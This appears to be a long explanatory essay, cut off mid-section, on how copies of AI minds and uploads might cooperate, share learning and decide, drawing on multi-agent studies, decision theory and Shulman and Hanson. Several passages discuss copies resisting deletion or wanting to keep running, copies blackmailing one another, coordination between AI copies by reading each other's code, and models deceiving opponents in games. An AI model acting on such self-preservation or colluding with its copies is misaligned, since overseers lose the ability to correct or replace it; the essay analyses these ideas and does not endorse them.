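The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the optimistic case in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines AI that can do almost anything a person can, and argues that people focus too much on how smart each system will be and too little on what a group of them gains from being digital. A company could spend a fortune on training one superb engineer, because it could spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects. Copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers. A central mind, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned.

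Patel thinks such firms would also evolve. A successful human company can't reproduce itself, because its strengths lie in particular people, but a company made of software could. It might also grow much larger than today's firms, because its members could communicate so easily. He doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the economy, because a firm's internal plans can stop matching reality unless something outside, such as profit and loss, corrects them. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right, and he assumes that the copies would all work for the firm's benefit.

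Running copies in parallel already works. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts three to five other agents to carry out parts of it. Patel's ideas about merging what the copies learn are much further from current practice.

### Passing on what one copy has learned

The simplest way to pass on a lesson is to write it down. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description. Later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Notes like this also work between different models, and people can read them. But they contain only what the writer managed to put into words, and a model's context window limits how many tokens, or word fragments, it can use at once. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system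 cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

An operator can also copy a mind's entire stored memory, so that a new instance starts with the same history. Combining two memories is harder, because together they may not fit in the context window, and their conclusions may contradict each other.

Training can pass on skills that nobody can put into words, because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how its network responds. Developers normally keep these fixed while a model is in use. They later train a new version and run it everywhere, so every new copy gets the skills, but only after that training.

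Suppose instead that one copy spends a year on pumps while another spends it on contracts, and that both change their own parameters as they learn. Averaging their parameters may not produce a mind with both skills. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, both of which start at 1. After training, one copy has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, while the other has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. Each copy still returns its input unchanged, but the averaged network has *a* = *b* = 1.25 and multiplies its input by about 1.56. Averaging can also give bad results in a real network, where billions of parameters interact, even if both copies work well.

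Merging works under favourable conditions. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged models that had started out identical and then been trained slightly differently on one task. The average was often more accurate than the best single model. Other methods combine models with different specialities, but the merged model is usually somewhat worse at each skill. In federated learning, many devices train copies of one model, and a server averages the changes frequently, before the copies drift far apart. If two copies have diverged for a year, training a single model on the records of both is more dependable, but it takes time and computing and misses whatever the records left out.

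Patel expects future copies to share their internal states directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) cites several experimental systems that communicate this way. Patel also mentions a possible drawback, since having to put a thought into a short message may force the sender to work out what matters.

### When copies make one another more useful

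A network effect occurs when belonging to a network becomes more valuable as more members join. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the standard example of a telephone, which is worth more to its owner when more households have one. The benefit can also be indirect. A popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to get serviced.

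Copies have a network effect only when each one does its job better because the others exist. A thousand copies that each keep the records of a different town do a thousand times as much work as one, but that alone doesn't make any of them better at its job. Sharing the cost of training makes each copy cheaper, which is an economy of scale. If the copy in one town found that a certain valve sticks in cold weather and told the other 999, that would be a network effect.

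In Katz and Shapiro's model, each new member adds value to the network, but less than the one before, and eventually almost none. They assumed this pattern, but there is good reason to expect it among copies, because they will often learn the same things. Suppose there are 100 useful lessons about pumps and each copy discovers one at random. The expected number of different lessons among *n* copies is 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). Ten copies would find about ten, 100 copies about 63, and 200 copies about 87. A thousand copies would find practically all of them, so the next copy would have almost nothing new to add. Copies with more varied work would take longer to reach this point.

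Katz and Shapiro also stress that the size of a network depends on which products work together. Any model or person that reads English can use a note about a sticking valve, so a network based on text can include a utility's human staff. A network based on sharing internal states would be faster but smaller, because those states would normally make sense only to copies of the same model.

### The cost of keeping everyone informed

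Each of *n* copies can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Since this counts every pair twice, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten copies form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Ten times as many copies therefore allow roughly a hundred times as many one-to-one conversations.

Copies can avoid most of these conversations by posting messages in one place. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board. A board reduces the number of connections, but the copies still have to read the messages. If 1,000 copies each post one message and read all the others, that makes 999,000 readings in total. Sending everything through a coordinator cuts this to 999 reports, but the coordinator has to read them all. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waited for each group of helpers to finish, so one slow search could hold up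 the rest.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this cost in teams of agents that built applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight members, and more tokens beyond that. The best size would probably differ for other work, and a team that uses the fewest tokens per agent doesn't necessarily produce the best application.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand opinions

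Copies can also work on the same question and take a vote. If each is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. But copies of one mind have the same training and often the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each of *n* copies is right with probability *p*, and give it a score of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let *r* be the correlation between the scores of any two copies. It is 0 if one copy's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r · p(1 − p). Adding these up gives the variance of the share of copies that are right:

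variance = [p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)r]

With *m* independent copies, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent copies that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

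If the correlation between copies is r, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/r independent copies. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the first hundred provide most of that benefit.

Separate runs of one model have correlated errors even if they never communicate. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that some questions are harder for the model than others, so all its runs tend to fail on the same ones.

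The formula describes how much the vote varies, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, its chance of error approaches the probability that some shared influence makes each member more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 20% of the time on the tenth, which is misleading. One copy is right 74% of the time. The majority in a very large group is right 90% of the time, and adding more copies can't improve on that. If copies were right 60% of the time on the tenth question, their errors would still be correlated, but the majority in a large enough group would get nearly every question right.

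What is wrong with the town's pump could be a misleading question of this kind, since a worn impeller and a blocked intake may give the same readings. If the copies all judge a worn impeller more likely, a thousand votes for it provide little more evidence than one.

### How similar language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found substantial correlation, which was stronger between models that were individually accurate or that shared a developer or base architecture. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so agreement doesn't prove a shared flaw. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) also found much higher correlations within model families than between them.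 Copies of one model share everything that members of a family do, so their errors probably correlate at least as strongly.

The evidence is less clear for open-ended work such as writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models produce strikingly similar responses even when there is no single right answer. Its main example was a request for a metaphor about time, to which the responses reportedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the responses in four ways and did not find the two clusters. They also object that the original study compared responses to one request with responses to unrelated requests, so much of the similarity may come from the shared topic. Some similarity remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the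 prompt reliably made responses more varied, so an operator can get some diversity from identical copies by instructing them differently.

### What copies gain by conferring

Batra and colleagues tested whether copies of a model can correct one another's mistakes, as people on a committee can. For each of three small open models, they had three copies debate 2,400 questions. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate raised accuracy over a simple vote by about one percentage point for two of the models and by less for the third. Compared with the control, it also raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. In debates of up to twelve rounds, the three copies together were worth close to one independent opinion.

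Many copies changed their minds before they had thought the question through. Batra and colleagues tested this by making copies answer immediately after reading the others' messages. With one of the models, 65% of the changes in debate had already happened at that point, compared with 22% of the changes in solitary reflection. The reasoning that followed often seemed to elaborate on a decision already made, so a transcript full of arguments is poor evidence that the copies checked one another's work.

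*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports debates among up to 30 copies. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies gave the equivalent of about 1.2 different answers. On free-form mathematics problems they gave about 1.8, compared with about six when they did not confer. In some tests, irrelevant messages from other problems helped a copy as much as a second look at its own answer, which suggests that the benefit came from thinking again and not from what the others wrote. Only teams that mixed different models exceeded the limit reached by identical copies.

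These results need careful interpretation. A group that unanimously gives the right answer also scores 1 on this measure of diversity, so a low score is not always bad. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the copies agreed almost completely before exchanging any messages. Most of the models were also far smaller than the best ones of 2026. Still, the studies give good reason to collect the copies' answers before letting them communicate.

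### Copies that know different things

If every copy has the same evidence, discussion can't add information about the answer, although it may help the copies use what they have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, identifies three conditions under which communication can add something: the copies have different evidence, as a thousand copies at a thousand wells would; they have an outside check, such as a program that tests their code; or they make different mistakes.

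Copies with different evidence also need to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model a choice among four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of them. After a debate, the group chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the facts was right 93% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. In 94% of cases, at least one copy left out something that only it could have contributed. Copies of a somewhat larger model did not share most of their reasoning and never found the right answer as a group, although a single copy with all the facts always did.

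More capable models may share information better, but if all the evidence fits in one context window, it is simpler to give it to one copy. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this for questions that require connecting several facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, single agents did as well as teams or better. The paper's explanation is that a message usually contains less than its sender knew, so every exchange can lose information.

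### Work that can be divided

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled test. It compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their results. Centralised teams had a coordinator, in decentralised teams all members could talk to one another, and hybrid teams combined the two. The table gives each team's success rate as a relative change from the single agent's.

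| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
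| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely between tasks. A question about a company's finances is easy to divide, since one agent can read official filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to craft the wall, and a third to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

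Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule is rough, even in their own results. Decentralised teams outperformed single agents on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded well over 45% of the time. Most teams did no better than single agents on command-line work, where single agents were below that threshold. The study's full statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, although it picked the best team structure in 87% of the cases held back to test it.

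The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These often-quoted figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for efficiency and other features of the teams. A coordinator who checks results may well help, but the independent teams were a weak comparison because nothing compared their answers or took a vote.

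Anthropic reported a larger gain for its research system in June 2025. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 copies led by the larger Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Copies should do best on this sort of question because no search depends on another.

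The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from teamwork, since the team could also use more tokens. Anthropic says that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Early versions also wasted many of their tokens. Some started 50 helpers for a simple question, and helpers with vague instructions repeated one another's searches.

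Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one quick answer from a single model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. Across 474 comparisons in which the single model had repeated answers or a matched budget, the teams did no better in 74%. Six of the nine studies were designed to scrutinise claims about teams, so this figure can't be taken as typical of all research on them.

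A team can still be worth its cost if it finishes sooner. Anthropic says running several agents and several searches at once cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A town without water might reasonably pay nearly four times as much to have the diagnosis in minutes.

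## How copies of one mind should decide, and whether they stay allied

Copies that work for different people can gain at each other's expense, unlike those in the experiments on teamwork, which all worked for the same operator on the same task. Suppose two copies of the networked mind each run a different town's well, and both wells draw on the same shrinking aquifer. In a drought, each copy has to decide, without contacting the other, whether to cut its pumping. Each cares only about its own town. If both cut back, each town gets a benefit of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cuts back, its town gets 0 and the other gets 5.

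The copies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which cutting back is cooperating and pumping as usual is defecting. Defecting is better for a copy's own town whatever the other copy does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But both towns are better off if both copies cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists generally expect two self-interested strangers to defect if they play such a game once. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should still defect when the other player is a copy that will probably reason the same way.

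### The dilemma with one's own copy

Let p be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whichever choice that is. An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its expected benefits are:

- cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). A copy that is certain of a match expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

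An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its action would bring about. Neither copy can influence the other, so the other copy's chance of cooperating, q, is the same whatever this one does:

- cooperate: 3q
- defect: 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is always positive. So a copy that follows this theory defects whatever the value of p, even if it is certain that the other copy will do the same.

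Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, took the causal side. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a visible thousand dollars, but receives a million if and only if a predictor expects them to leave the thousand. Lewis noted that one can predict somebody by putting a replica of them in the same position and watching what it does, and that a fellow prisoner is a replica of a sort. Causal and evidential decision theory give different advice once the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the thousand divided by the million. That threshold is 50.05%, so two people who are only slightly alike could face the same problem as two copies. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed that the two puzzles are identical, while Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis.

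A high rate of agreement is not enough to make evidential theorists cooperate. Suppose each copy makes its own random draw, which comes up "cooperate" nine times in ten. The copies will match 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But a copy that knew these odds would learn nothing about the other's draw from its own. It would expect 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating, so it would defect under either theory. One copy's choice is evidence about the other's only if the two choices have a common cause, such as shared reasoning. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of one model can make different choices from the same instructions.

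Critics say evidential theory fails to distinguish causing a good result from producing evidence of one. In one example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. Defenders answer that a smoker who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about their genes by smoking. The case of two exact copies differs from the smoker's because the copies may share the whole process of deciding, not only an early craving.

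The usual objection to causal theory is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", a nickname mentioned in the dialogue *Newcomb University*. Two copies get 3 each if they follow evidential theory but only 1 each if they follow causal theory. Causal theorists reply that each of the poorer copies did as well as it could against an opponent that was going to defect. Leslie (1991) finds this reply too weak when the other player is an exact double. He argues that if a distant half of the universe mirrored his own, he could get a bird killed there by throwing a stone at the corresponding bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as true causation for getting things done. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a third theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of the reasoning that both copies run. Exact copies that follow this theory cooperate.

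### Superrationality

In a 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter described offering twenty friends the same payoffs in dollars. Each friend chose once, to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all nineteen others. They would each get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each.

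Hofstadter had hoped that everybody would cooperate. He argued that if reason dictates an answer, every rational player must reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different counties both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, then, and cooperation pays more. He called a group superrational if its members are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. He answered the charge that this was voodoo by saying that nothing passes between the players. A child who corrects a mistake in the division changes their own belief about what the other child wrote, but not the other child's answer.

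The argument assumes that reason alone settles the matter, which is what evidential and causal theorists disagree about. Copies can match without that assumption. As Lewis noted, two players may also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality, and two copies with the same bad habit would match just as reliably. But copies match only while they see the problem in the same way. For example, a copy that has spent a month with a mayor who cheats may expect less of everyone than the other copies do.

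Copies sometimes do badly because they choose alike. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a prize, but nobody gets it unless exactly one person claims. Twenty copies that had to order one spare pump would have the same problem. If they can't tell themselves apart, the best they can do is for each to order with a probability of 1/20, and then exactly one will order about 38% of the time. An operator can ensure that exactly one orders by numbering the copies in advance and giving the job to the first.

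### Reading each other's code

Software minds might be able to inspect each other before choosing, an advantage Hofstadter's friends lacked. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) summarises Tennenholtz's solution, in which both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If one player instead submits a program that defects, the other program detects the difference and defects too, so the defector gets 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by switching, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Even a causal theorist can accept this result, because each player's program affects what the other program does.

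Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates Tennenholtz's more general theorem that programs can sustain any feasible set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff an opponent could force on them. Many of these sets favour one side, so the two copies at the aquifer could still argue about which town gets more water.

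Comparing code letter by letter is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, would make such a program defect against an otherwise identical one. Two copies of a mind could fail the test after a single afternoon in which each learned something new.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they are not. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S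 is true", the system can prove S itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let A mean that one FairBot cooperates and B that the other does.
2. If A has a proof, the other FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, a proof of B makes A true.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. The formal system can establish all this from the two programs' definitions, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".
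5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

Cooperation doesn't require exact copies, because the proof depends on what the programs do and not on how they are written. Two FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems. No opponent can exploit a FairBot whose own formal system proves only true statements, a condition that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also states. But a FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 5. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

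In practice, a program can search only for proofs up to some length. Versions of Löb's theorem cover this case, and two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough. But Barasz and colleagues admit that their agents are often very far from efficient. A software mind built on a neural network would be much harder to analyse, since nobody can yet prove much about what billions of parameters will do in a new situation. The copy would also have to know that the other copy would actually run the code it was reading. Even then, the other copy's choice might depend on something outside the code, such as that morning's water level.

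Language models do not always write cooperative programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs and observed some strategies that cooperated, some that maximised the model's own payoff, and some that deceived the opponent.

### Not knowing which copy one is

Two copies can have identical code and still differ in where they are, what they have seen since copying, and who benefits from their work. But right after copying, neither may know which one it is. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, showed how this uncertainty could influence even a completely selfish agent.

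Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message from his enemies, who never lie. They have created a duplicate of him, who is having exactly the same experiences in a replica of his base, and they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates. But the duplicate is reading the same message and also remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga argues that anyone in this position should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and so should surrender.

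Elga supports the equal odds with a simpler case. While a man named Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The argument has three premises about what Al should then believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%, because waking up has told him nothing about the coin.
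2. If he supposes that he is Al, it is still 10%, because the duplication happens either way.
3. If he supposes that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it is again 10%.

Premises 2 and 3 can both hold only if "tails and I am Al" is as likely as "tails and I am the duplicate". Tails has a probability of 90%, so each has a probability of 45%. To satisfy premise 2, "heads and I am Al" must then be 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". The probability of "I am Al" is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

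Premise 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that one of the two possibilities in premise 3 is true. Elga claims this person has learned nothing about the coin, since somebody with these memories would have woken either way.

A critic can object that this claim already assumes the equal odds. Suppose Al trusts his memories enough to be 90% sure that he is Al. Then "heads and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" each have a probability of 9%. If only Al can wake after heads and only the duplicate can wake after tails, then on waking he should raise his estimate of heads from 10% to 50%. Elga thinks this jump is plainly wrong, but someone who thinks Al has reason to trust his memories would expect it.

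Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more broadly that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin involves risk, because its odds are known. Nobody tossed a coin to decide whether the person reading the message would be Dr. Evil, so he may have no basis for any particular odds. Weatherson also argues that such principles lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical situations. With infinitely many duplicates, for instance, no equal shares of confidence can add up to 100%. Elga himself is uneasy that, under his principle, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with duplicates who would suffer if they surrendered, and his enemies could have answered with still more duplicates of their own.

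A copy at work is usually uncertain which town it serves only until it reads the town's name. Until then, the uncertainty gives it a selfish reason to make a fair agreement. If it thinks it is equally likely to serve either town, it expects a payoff of 3 if both cut back, 2.5 on average if only one does, and 1 if neither does, so it would vote for both to cut back. Once it knows its town, it gains by breaking the agreement, so the agreement has to be binding.

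### Same values, different interests

The copies at the aquifer have the same values in one sense, since each wants its own town to have water, but their interests conflict because "my own town" refers to a different place for each. The two towns' combined benefit is 6 if both copies cut back, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If both copies wanted to maximize that total, cutting back would be better whatever the other did, so causal theorists would cooperate too. A wish to stay running creates the same kind of conflict as the wish to serve one's own town, because identical copies with that wish compete for the same computer.

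Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour copies with shared interests. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations (uploads) whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Such a group could save the state of a worker at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest. Emulations that feared deletion would resist these practices, and where wages barely covered the cost of computing, they could end up earning too little to pay for their own.

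Shulman gives several reasons why a copy might accept deletion. Some people think that survival is a matter of psychological continuity, and on that view being replaced by a copy from the night before would be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, though nearly as many thought the person dies. Other copies might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country. Shulman also distinguishes copy-descendants, the future versions of a copy, from copy-siblings, which come from the same original. Even a mind that cared only about its descendants would want them to care about one another, because it would value them all.

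Experience could still change the copies' values, so Shulman proposes replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. He suggests a government could staff its army and police with billions of such copies, and warns that they could make a tyranny permanent as well as enforce a liberal constitution. Rival superorganisms could also police a treaty together by sending joint teams of copies to inspect each side and regularly resetting those copies.

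The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would be worth the effort of maintaining them. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he notes that organisms and firms keep values aligned fairly well on a small scale, but nations do so much less well. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Constantly resetting the copies also has a drawback, because a copy deleted every evening loses what it learned. If the copies instead keep running and adapt to different jobs, they may be hard to merge. Even copies with identical values can coordinate badly, for example if each has different information.

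Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman expects. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. People would need property rights anyway to stop theft between unrelated emulations, and extending them to copies of one mind would add little expense. This is a good argument against the need for superorganisms, but it depends on an authority that can enforce the terms on a copy that has changed its mind.

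In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects all emulations of one human to form a clan, whose members would trust one another more than families or identical twins do today. A clan would borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate wages as a unit. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that are made at the start of a workday and end or retire by the close of it. Spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from what they do. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as something they chose not to remember rather than as a death.

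His clans are allied but not united. They try to keep members from arguing or competing, and members bond better if they avoid meeting directly. A newly copied team soon develops its own culture, and most emulations identify in daily life with their job and colleagues. Favouritism within clans causes so much trouble that the society needs strong rules against it. Econlib's commentary on the book objects that if emulations were as obedient as robots, they would belong to their human owners' teams and have no reason to form clans. The objection fits present software well, since two instances of one model may work for rival companies and follow opposite instructions.

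Copies of a mind that did act for itself would have plenty to disagree about. If it had saved $10,000, both copies would remember earning the money, so memory would give neither a better claim. Both would know the same passwords and secrets, so each could impersonate or blackmail the other. A spur that had discovered something during the day might want to keep running the next day, even though its clan had promised the computer to a fresh copy. The original's consent may not settle that dispute, because the original agreed before knowing what the spur would learn. It would be easiest to agree before copying to divide the savings, change the passwords and decide by lot who continues, because no one yet knows which copy will benefit.

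Shulman and Hanson disagree less about small groups than about large ones. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it easier to share values, but sees no reason to expect this across a civilisation. Neither has evidence from actual emulations, and both reason from human minds, which evolved to care about their own survival. Developers might be able to train a software mind that never cared about its own survival. Its copies would not quarrel over which of them continue, but they could still quarrel if their operators wanted different things.

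### Language models told that they face themselves

Researchers can at least observe how today's models treat supposed copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. With two players, each point contributed returns only 0.8 to its contributor, so a selfish player does best in any one round by giving nothing. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

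Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model to prioritise the common good, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. In half the games they told each model that it was playing another AI agent, and in the other half they falsely told it that it was playing itself. They ran 100 games for each combination.

Telling the four models that they were playing against themselves had an effect that depended on their instructions. Their average contributions fell by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round when both players had instructions to serve the common good, and rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both had selfish instructions. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were responding to the idea of an opponent with similar reasoning abilities, but the models rarely mentioned playing themselves.

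A second study reworded the instructions, stopped naming the opponent in every round and stopped asking for reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and several changed direction. For example, a selfish Claude playing a public-spirited GPT-4o contributed 3.9 points more in the first study when told it faced itself, but 0.3 points less in the second. Claude had sometimes remarked on the repeated reminders in the first study, once complaining that it had received the seventh. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the strange way the game presented the opponent.

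Only the third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played 50 games under each set of instructions. Claude with public-spirited instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing itself, the opposite of the first study's result. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 began to hold back earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

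The real copies played one another whether or not they knew it, so these differences measure the effect of a name rather than of actual similarity. The games also don't show whether any model reasoned as Hofstadter did, because over 20 rounds a player can have the ordinary motive of encouraging others to contribute. A single round with real copies would remove that motive, and varying the payoffs would show whether the models switch from defecting to cooperating near the point that evidential theory predicts. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked language models about problems like Newcomb's. The more capable models tended to favour evidential theory, but they had nothing of their own to lose.

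## What uploading would preserve of a person's power to act

An upload would start with a particular person's memory of living in a body, which no language model has. Suppose technicians upload the repairer who usually looks after the town's pump. The upload would remember how a worn bearing feels but would have no hands to feel one with. How much of the repairer's power to act it would keep depends on how well the software reproduces the brain and on what sort of body, if any, the upload is given.

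### Scanning a brain and running it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a detailed plan after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They call a model of a brain an emulation if it reproduces the brain's inner workings as well as its outward behaviour. Its builders would not have to understand how a brain produces thought. They would need an inventory of the parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The plan has five stages:

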